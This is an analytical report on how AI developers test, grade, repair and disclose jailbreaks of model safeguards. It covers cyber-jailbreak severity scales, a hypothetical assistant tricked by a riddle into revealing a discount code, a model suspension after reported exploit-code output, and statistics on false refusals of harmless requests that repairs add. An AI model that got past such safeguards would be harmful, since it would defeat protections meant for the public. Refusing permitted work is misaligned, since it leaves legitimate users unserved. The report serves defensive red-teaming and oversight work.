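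Repairs also tend to increase false refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on requests it had marked as harmful or harmless. According to OpenAI, refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 4.7%. A team can make the same comparison on one system before and after a repair. It should also compare the repaired system with a version from before the last several repairs. If each repair adds 0.1 points of false refusals, no single increase will look large, but twenty repairs could add two points.

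### Grading how serious an attack is

OpenAI first screens cyber jailbreaks with a small part of ExploitBench. It runs the full benchmark on those that pass, to see how much of the model's ability each one preserves.

In July 2026, after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from adding the scores on four axes:

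- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum grade. Graders may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick repair, but they may not lower it.

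Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A grade therefore needs a date, and may need lowering once other tools can find the same flaws.

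The discoverability axis seems weaker. A technique can score zero on it because a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, but that is weak evidence of how soon someone else will find it. Graders could choose to correct for this by raising the final level.

Developers also have an incentive to grade leniently, because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that developers publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

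### Did the repair fix one attack or the whole class?

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives away the staff discount code when a customer asks for a riddle whose answer is the code. One engineer blocks messages that resemble the successful request (repair A). Another adds a second model that reads each reply and judges whether a customer could work out the code from it (repair B). A colleague who knows how the attack worked, but not how either repair works, then writes variants. In this invented example, the results are:

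| What the tester sends | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 80% succeed | 0% | 0% |
| The same request in other words | 76% | 70% | 3% |
| Requests for other word puzzles | 64% | 65% | 5% |
| Requests to disguise the code in other ways | 41% | 40% | 22% |
| Ordinary customers' questions | 0.5% refused | 0.5% | 2% |

The two repairs look the same in the first row. Repair A fixed one string and fails when the wording changes. Repair B fixed most of the word-puzzle class and some of the wider class of disguises, but with four times as many false refusals.

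The "before" column matters because a variant that never worked on the old system can't show that the new one improved. Testers should measure the old system's rates with fresh runs instead of simply keeping every variant that got through once, because some will have succeeded by luck and would do worse on a second run even without a repair. A small sample can also miss remaining weaknesses. Zero successes among 20 independent variants is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%.

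The shop's third option is to take the code away from the assistant and have the checkout apply the discount when an employee logs in, so that no riddle can reveal the code. This is the best kind of repair, and testers should always ask whether it is possible. It works for secrets and for permissions, such as an agent's ability to send payments. It is much less practical for general knowledge of chemistry or programming, which the model needs to help legitimate users.

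Developers disagree about how feasible it is to repair a whole class of jailbreaks at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class after training on a few examples. Each view could be right for some classes, and a table like the shop's would show which view holds for a given repair.

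### The UK AI Security Institute's rounds on GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 launched in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI went through several rounds in which the Institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and the Institute attacked it again. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported.

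The system card describes all the rounds together, without saying how many there were, how many jailbreaks each produced or how long each took. These figures would help show whether the repairs were working. If the first universal jailbreak took three hours in one round and thirty in the next, the repairs helped a lot, even though both rounds ended in failure. If it took three hours each time, OpenAI was probably fixing only individual attacks. But the testers may also have learned the system so well between rounds that their progress cancelled out real improvements. Adding a new team in each round would help distinguish these explanations.

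Every round up to launch produced a universal jailbreak, so the Institute had not yet completed a test of the repairs made after the last round. OpenAI could rerun the reported attacks itself, but it had no result from the Institute on whether those repairs held against new variants. It committed to more testing with the Institute after launch.

According to the same card, OpenAI mitigated every finding from four private testing organisations before launch. The organisations had started on June 3 and worked for more than a month, so there was time to repair and retest.

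### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

In one case in the Amazon report that prompted the order, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic argued from its own tests that weaker models could do the same. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

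The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the technique as a way to get help that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic described it as a minor intrusion into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. These accounts are compatible because the safeguard did fail, but in an area where Anthropic thought failure would do little harm.

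Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the report. The government lifted the order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

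The 99% figure covers "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or a result for variants, so the figure corresponds to the first row of the shop's table. The classifier may well do better than repair A, because Anthropic trained it to recognise a kind of behaviour rather than specific wording, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

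Anthropic gave no rate for the extra harmless requests that the new classifier flags. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic said earlier that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure predates the repair and isn't a false refusal rate, because it includes correct interventions. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a false refusal does less harm than if the user got no answer.

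If Anthropic's account of the severity is right, this repair probably prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used a weaker model to find the same vulnerabilities. It also made work harder for programmers whose debugging requests now trigger the classifier. The repair's main benefit was probably getting the model back into service. The government may have had unpublished reasons for concern, but the case shows how pressure to close a particular report can drive a repair.

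Under Anthropic's draft scale, the Amazon technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain and so counted as informational. That score alone would not settle much, because Anthropic was a party to the dispute and drafted the scale after it. It helps that Amazon, whose researchers found the technique, is one of the companies working on the scale. Anthropic has also promised to give the government its new safeguards after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently, which would provide the outside retest in step 6.

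### Reporting a flaw privately

Software companies have long handled reported flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, often a few months, and then the researcher may publish. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has passed reports to the affected companies and helped them agree on timing.

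Much of the routine for reporting software vulnerabilities applies directly to AI safeguards. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, written for ordinary software, recommends a contact route that is easy to find, a secure web form that accepts anonymous reports, and a unique reference number for each report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% provided no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

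*From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, considers how far the software approach suits safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also want developers to have mature security management first, because otherwise nobody may handle the reports properly.

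They left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. The second problem undermines the usual deadline for publication. Publishing an ordinary bug in one company's product does limited damage once the company has repaired it and customers have updated. But if a jailbreak also works on four rivals' models, publishing it after one company's repair exposes the rivals. If one of those models is available to download, its developer can't recall the copies. Publishing a working jailbreak in full may therefore never be safe, though publishing a general description often will be.

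Hosted models have an advantage over most software because the developer can change a classifier for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI security are "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. That seems too pessimistic about the basic routine, since a reference number, a named contact and a deadline for a reply work as well for a jailbreak as for a software flaw. The objection is stronger about who must repair a weakness that several companies share.

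Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. They also found that both companies' weapons bounties forbid participants to disclose findings without permission, and that Anthropic's restriction applies even after a repair. It is unclear whether a participant could warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without such an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies.

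Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each takes to repair its models. Publishing repair times would put useful pressure on slow companies, but a repair should count as finished only when the system passes the variant test. If blocking the reported text were enough, repair A would look excellent.

### A schedule for the four tests

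No standard sets the intervals, so the schedule below is a suggestion for a developer whose system could do serious harm. A shop with a simple assistant could do much less.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every change to the model, prompt, classifiers, thresholds, tools or searchable documents | Regression test, including harmless requests |
| Every night | A small sample of the regression suite, to catch unannounced changes |
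| Every week or two | Automated adaptation test with a fixed budget |
| Every three months | Baseline test with newly published attacks, with and without the safeguards |
| Every six months | Novel-attack test by people who have not attacked the system before |
| Before releasing a new base model or redesigned safeguard | All four tests |
| After an outside discovery | The repair cycle, the regression suite, a novel-attack search for related techniques, and an adaptation test of the repaired system |

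Before the Astra launch, OpenAI followed something like the release row, combining its regression tests with a new round of red teaming. For GPT-5.6, it also promised to run automated red teaming continuously after launch.

The interval between searches limits how quickly a developer can respond. If a team searches every T days and a repair takes r days, a jailbreak that attackers find just after one search can stay open for T + r days, even if the next search finds it immediately. With a repair time of 18 days, the time it took to resolve the Fable 5 order, a quarterly search could leave a jailbreak open for 109 days. To close it within 30 days, the team would have to search at least every 12 days. Searches also miss some jailbreaks, so the developer still needs traffic monitoring and a channel for outside reports.

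Scheduled adaptation tests should use the same budget each time so that the team can plot the effort needed for the first successful attack across runs. If that effort fell while the system stayed the same, it would mean that attackers' tools had improved.

When outsiders discover an attack technique, the team should also try it on its other products. GPT-5.6, for instance, came in three sizes, and only the two larger ones had the detectors that read the model's internal activity. Repairing those detectors would not protect the smallest model.

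## Practical limits of red-team validation

A developer could run these tests for years, pass them all, and still release a system that an outsider can quickly break. This can happen because testers cannot try every possible attack, few people do this work, they measure results in different ways, and much of their work is never made public.

### What a failed search is worth

The rule of three and similar statistical bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Attackers undermine this assumption because they abandon methods that fail and look for ones the testers didn't think of. If no attack succeeds in a test, the result can therefore put an upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks, but not of attacks in general.

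Past experience is another reason for caution. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, disclosed that the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Suppose a reader concludes from this record that the next system has a 95% chance of having one too. A team with a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, if there is one, searches the system and finds nothing. The chance that one exists is now

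0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.85

Even after a fairly thorough search, the system very probably has a universal jailbreak.

A failed search is better evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes than of whether one exists. If a team finds jailbreaks at random times, on average one every m hours, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m). That chance is about 5% when m is T/3, so 100 hours without a jailbreak suggest that the team would need at least 33 hours on average to find one. The estimate applies only to the same team with the same access. For example, AISI often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's search found none.

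### How uneven protection is

AISI measures protection by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. These timings come from its report and from Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the leader of its red team:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| One model, narrow biological misuse against other harmful requests | about 10 minutes (other requests) | about 5 hours (biological) |
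| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The 40-fold difference in the first row is encouraging, but the two times measure different work. The expert used a public jailbreak on the older system but had to invent one for the newer system. AISI did not name the systems, and if they came from different companies, part of the difference may not reflect progress over six months. Luck also affects single timings. If search times vary like waits for random events, the times for two equally strong systems would differ at least tenfold in about 18% of comparisons and at least 40-fold in about 5%.

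According to AISI, the differences between systems mostly depend on how much a company invests in building and testing safeguards, and which products get its best ones. A monitor trained to catch biological misuse does not protect against misuse in other subjects. Subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying customers. Even within a defended category, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

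Buyers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitor can't.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to protect because users can remove the safeguards. The published summary of Davies's talk describes these models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

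AISI had published no second edition of its report by late November 2026, so its 2025 timings remain its fullest public set. The 2026 evidence is more scattered. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Protection against hacking requests may have improved since the talk, when requests outside biology took about ten minutes, but Davies did not give a separate time for hacking.

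FAR.AI's tests also show protection improving in one domain but not in others. Its expert found ten combinations that were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the *AI Security Leaderboard* found at least as many universal jailbreaks on the newer model as on the older one. Testing only biology would have shown a clear improvement.

### Why hours are hard to compare

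Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and the team is working on better ones. One difficulty is that testers bring knowledge and tools from earlier rounds. Suppose a team spends 400 hours building a search program, then uses it to break ten models in six hours each. The team could report six hours per model, or 46 if it divided the building time among the models. An attacker who had to build the program to break just one model would need 406 hours, while an attacker with a leaked copy might need six or fewer.

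Testers' growing experience also hides improvements in safeguards. If a safeguard becomes twice as hard to break while the testers become twice as fast, the reported time to break it stays the same. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improve, and expects this to continue.

Access to a developer's systems and internal information also makes testers faster. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and its monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards on request, which lets testers study one layer at a time before attacking them all together. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which equally skilled teams attack the same system with and without this access.

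Teams also stop testing at different points. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak in each of two systems after five hours. If they continue for another 20 hours, they might find no more in one system and six more in the other. The second system is more vulnerable, but a team that stopped at the first success would report five hours for both. A developer planning repairs should pay for the extra hours, because fixing one weakness out of seven leaves the system almost as exposed as before.

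The definition of success matters as much for the time needed to find a jailbreak as it does for attack success rates, because a team that stops timing at an easier target will report a shorter time. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI initially set an easier target for GPT-5.6, asking its private testers only for prohibited output on several examples, and ran longer benchmarks on the attacks afterwards.

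AISI's timings measure how long experts took to develop an attack, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. It also warns that the timings show only when a model starts to comply, not whether a novice could use the answers.

Red-teaming hours are most useful when the team, the access and the stopping rule stay the same. To reduce the effect of experience, a developer could hire testers who have never seen the system and have them attack both the old and new versions, with half starting with each version.

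CSET suggests another measure, edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Testers could use it to compare the prompts that defeat successive versions of a model. It is easy to calculate but measures effort poorly, because someone can write a long disguised prompt in a minute or spend weeks finding the right short phrase. FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid that problem but assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so FAR.AI recommends using the figures to compare models rather than as real prices.

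### Too few testers

AISI, one of the largest government bodies doing this work, has only about 100 employees for all its research, according to The New York Times. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The UK government has backed AISI with £360 million, probably spread over several years. CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million in 2026.

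Developers can make up for some of the shortage with computing power, as OpenAI did in its very large automated search of GPT-5.6. Most customers and universities can't afford a search on that scale, so the companies selling the product are often the ones able to search it most thoroughly.

Experts are scarce, and they also concentrate on a few subjects. Outside testers mostly attack safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, which are the safeguards companies have put the most effort into. FAR.AI reasons that a system that fails on these subjects is probably weak on others. But a good result on biological weapons is almost no evidence about safeguards against fraud or harassment.

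Even AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says both gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who rely on continued access have a reason to soften their criticism. AISI has still reported that it broke every system it tested, which suggests this hasn't silenced it, but a small company that earns most of its income from one developer might find it harder to be candid.

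### What outsiders cannot check

Until December 2025, AISI mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It still keeps much of its research private. Its public comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour systems names neither, so customers can learn that some products are much better protected but not which ones.

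Private testers face similar restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found confidentiality rules in two companies' weapons bounties that may prevent participants from saying that a company has described a result too favorably. Companies' contracts with professional testing firms are mostly not public, so outsiders can't tell how much those firms may reveal.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which it used to decide that the safeguards were good enough. It withheld four scenarios of novel biological threats, which it developed with outside experts and shared with selected third parties. Its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers wrote for six tasks based on those scenarios. OpenAI would be reckless to publish the scenarios, but without them readers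 can't tell how hard the test was, so they can't judge whether 93.5% is a good score.

Publishing the wording of an attack or of a monitor's instructions helps attackers. Omitting the number of testing rounds, the hours spent, the number of jailbreaks found or the definition of success is harder to justify, because these details would be of little use to attackers, though one might use such figures to choose the weakest product. FAR.AI found a reasonable compromise for its leaderboard. It named the models and published the results, but removed operational details and sent the companies an unredacted version before release. Governments, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established researchers can request the full version.

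Developers also choose which tests to publish. Suppose a company hires five teams, and each has a 50% chance of breaking the safeguard. The chance that at least one fails to break it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If the company published only that team's result, its statement that "independent experts found no universal jailbreak" would be true but misleading. There is no public evidence that a leading developer has done this, and OpenAI did publish AISI's finding that it broke GPT-5.6 in every round. But readers can't rule it out unless they know how many tests took place. Companies could remove the doubt by announcing each outside test before it starts, as medical researchers do with trials, and later reporting every result.

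### The system tested and the system in use

Even a complete report can describe a system that differs from the one customers use. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that the results come from offline tests except where noted. It also generally treats them as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing power per answer, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but readers who use Pro are relying on OpenAI's judgement about when separate tests are needed.

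One product can also have several sets of safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained a standard refusal boundary and a stricter one for accounts it considers higher risk, and it gives vetted defenders more permissive access. A refusal rate measured at one boundary is weak evidence about the others. Combining attack results from the stricter boundary with false refusals from the standard one would make the product look better than it is for any customer.

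A difference between the tested system and the real one can make the test too harsh or too lenient. Exempting testers from account bans makes their task easier than a real attacker's. Testing a chatbot without its web search leaves out attacks that arrive through web pages. CSET points out that testing a model alone can't reveal weaknesses in how it interacts with other services. It also can't show how much harm a successful attack would do, since help with a cyberattack is more dangerous when the target is poorly defended.

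### Does red teaming reassure more than it informs?

CSET argues that red teaming only measures how a system might fail, but people often take a company's promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" as a guarantee that the model will be safe. CSET prefers to call a result a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". Developers also choose testers and scenarios based on their guesses about what could go wrong, so they may not test for a harm that nobody expected.

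Differences between testers make the problem worse. Raconteur reports that safety institutes and regulators in different countries use different methods, and that some critics therefore reject such tests as a basis for calling a model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the differences between the British and American institutes, even though both companies submit models to AISI. Their complaint is fair, but companies would soon train their models to pass a common test. The four tests need common reporting rules much more than common attacks.

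CSET's proposed reforms go beyond testing an unguarded version for comparison. It suggests that testers:

- examine whole systems, with their connected services, as well as single models
- repeat the tests regularly, because models, safeguards and red teams all change
- release a model to a small group before everyone else, to learn how people really use it
- try defining the few things a model may do, instead of listing everything it may not

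The last idea would suit a customer-service assistant much better than a general chatbot, whose users expect it to discuss almost anything.

CSET also wants companies to reveal enough for outsiders to judge how well they ran a test, and a body such as NIST to collect best practices. It suggests that legal liability for harm might push companies to test more thoroughly, but concedes that harm from a model's answers is hard to quantify. Liability might also lead companies to publish less about their tests, even if they test more.

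Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks on any company's models. The scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and uses much the same four axes as Anthropic's earlier draft. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale until then. A shared scale should make disputes like the one over Fable 5 easier to settle. It won't help interpret a test that found no jailbreaks, because it doesn't measure how thorough the search was.

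Testers say their work has made systems safer. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". FAR.AI reports that the strongest safeguards it tested came from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and were much more robust than earlier versions. AISI adds that imperfect safeguards are still useful because they delay the point when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

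This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to improve safeguards, though it's hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the testers. AISI also credits new training methods and extra monitors, which companies might have added anyway. CSET is right that testing alone doesn't fix weaknesses, but developers need to know about a weakness before they can fix it.

The reply does not address the complaint about reassurance, however. A round of testing that uncovers ten weaknesses can be very valuable to a developer, but a customer who sees only "tested by outside experts" learns almost nothing from it. The customer needs at least a summary of the details that make the test informative to the developer.

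### A checklist for reading a published result

The checklist below shows what such a summary should contain, with AISI's test of GPT-5.6 before its July 2026 launch as an example. If a report leaves out an item, the cautious choice is to assume the answer that makes the safeguard look weakest. For instance, if a report omits the effort behind an attack that a safeguard survived, readers should assume the effort was small.

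| Item | What to look for | What OpenAI published about AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact model and safeguards, the dates, and any changes before release | OpenAI changed the system between rounds and had worked to block the reported jailbreaks by launch; no separate result for the version released |
| Layers switched on | Refusal training, classifiers, monitors and account bans, each listed as on or off | Classifiers and a monitor were apparently on; no mention of whether bans applied |
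| Attacker access | What the testers could see and change, and what they knew in advance | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier decisions |
| Effort | People, hours, queries and money, including the attempts that failed, and when the testers stopped | Jailbreaks "often developed within hours"; no number of rounds, people or total hours |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, who or what judged it, and how much ability the model kept | Universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks that appeared to preserve the model's ability; no numerical threshold |
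| False refusals | The rate on ordinary and borderline harmless requests, at the same settings as the attacks | No rate given with the result |
| What was withheld | Which details the developer left out and why, and whether any outsider saw them | The attacks themselves, which is reasonable, and the number found in each round |
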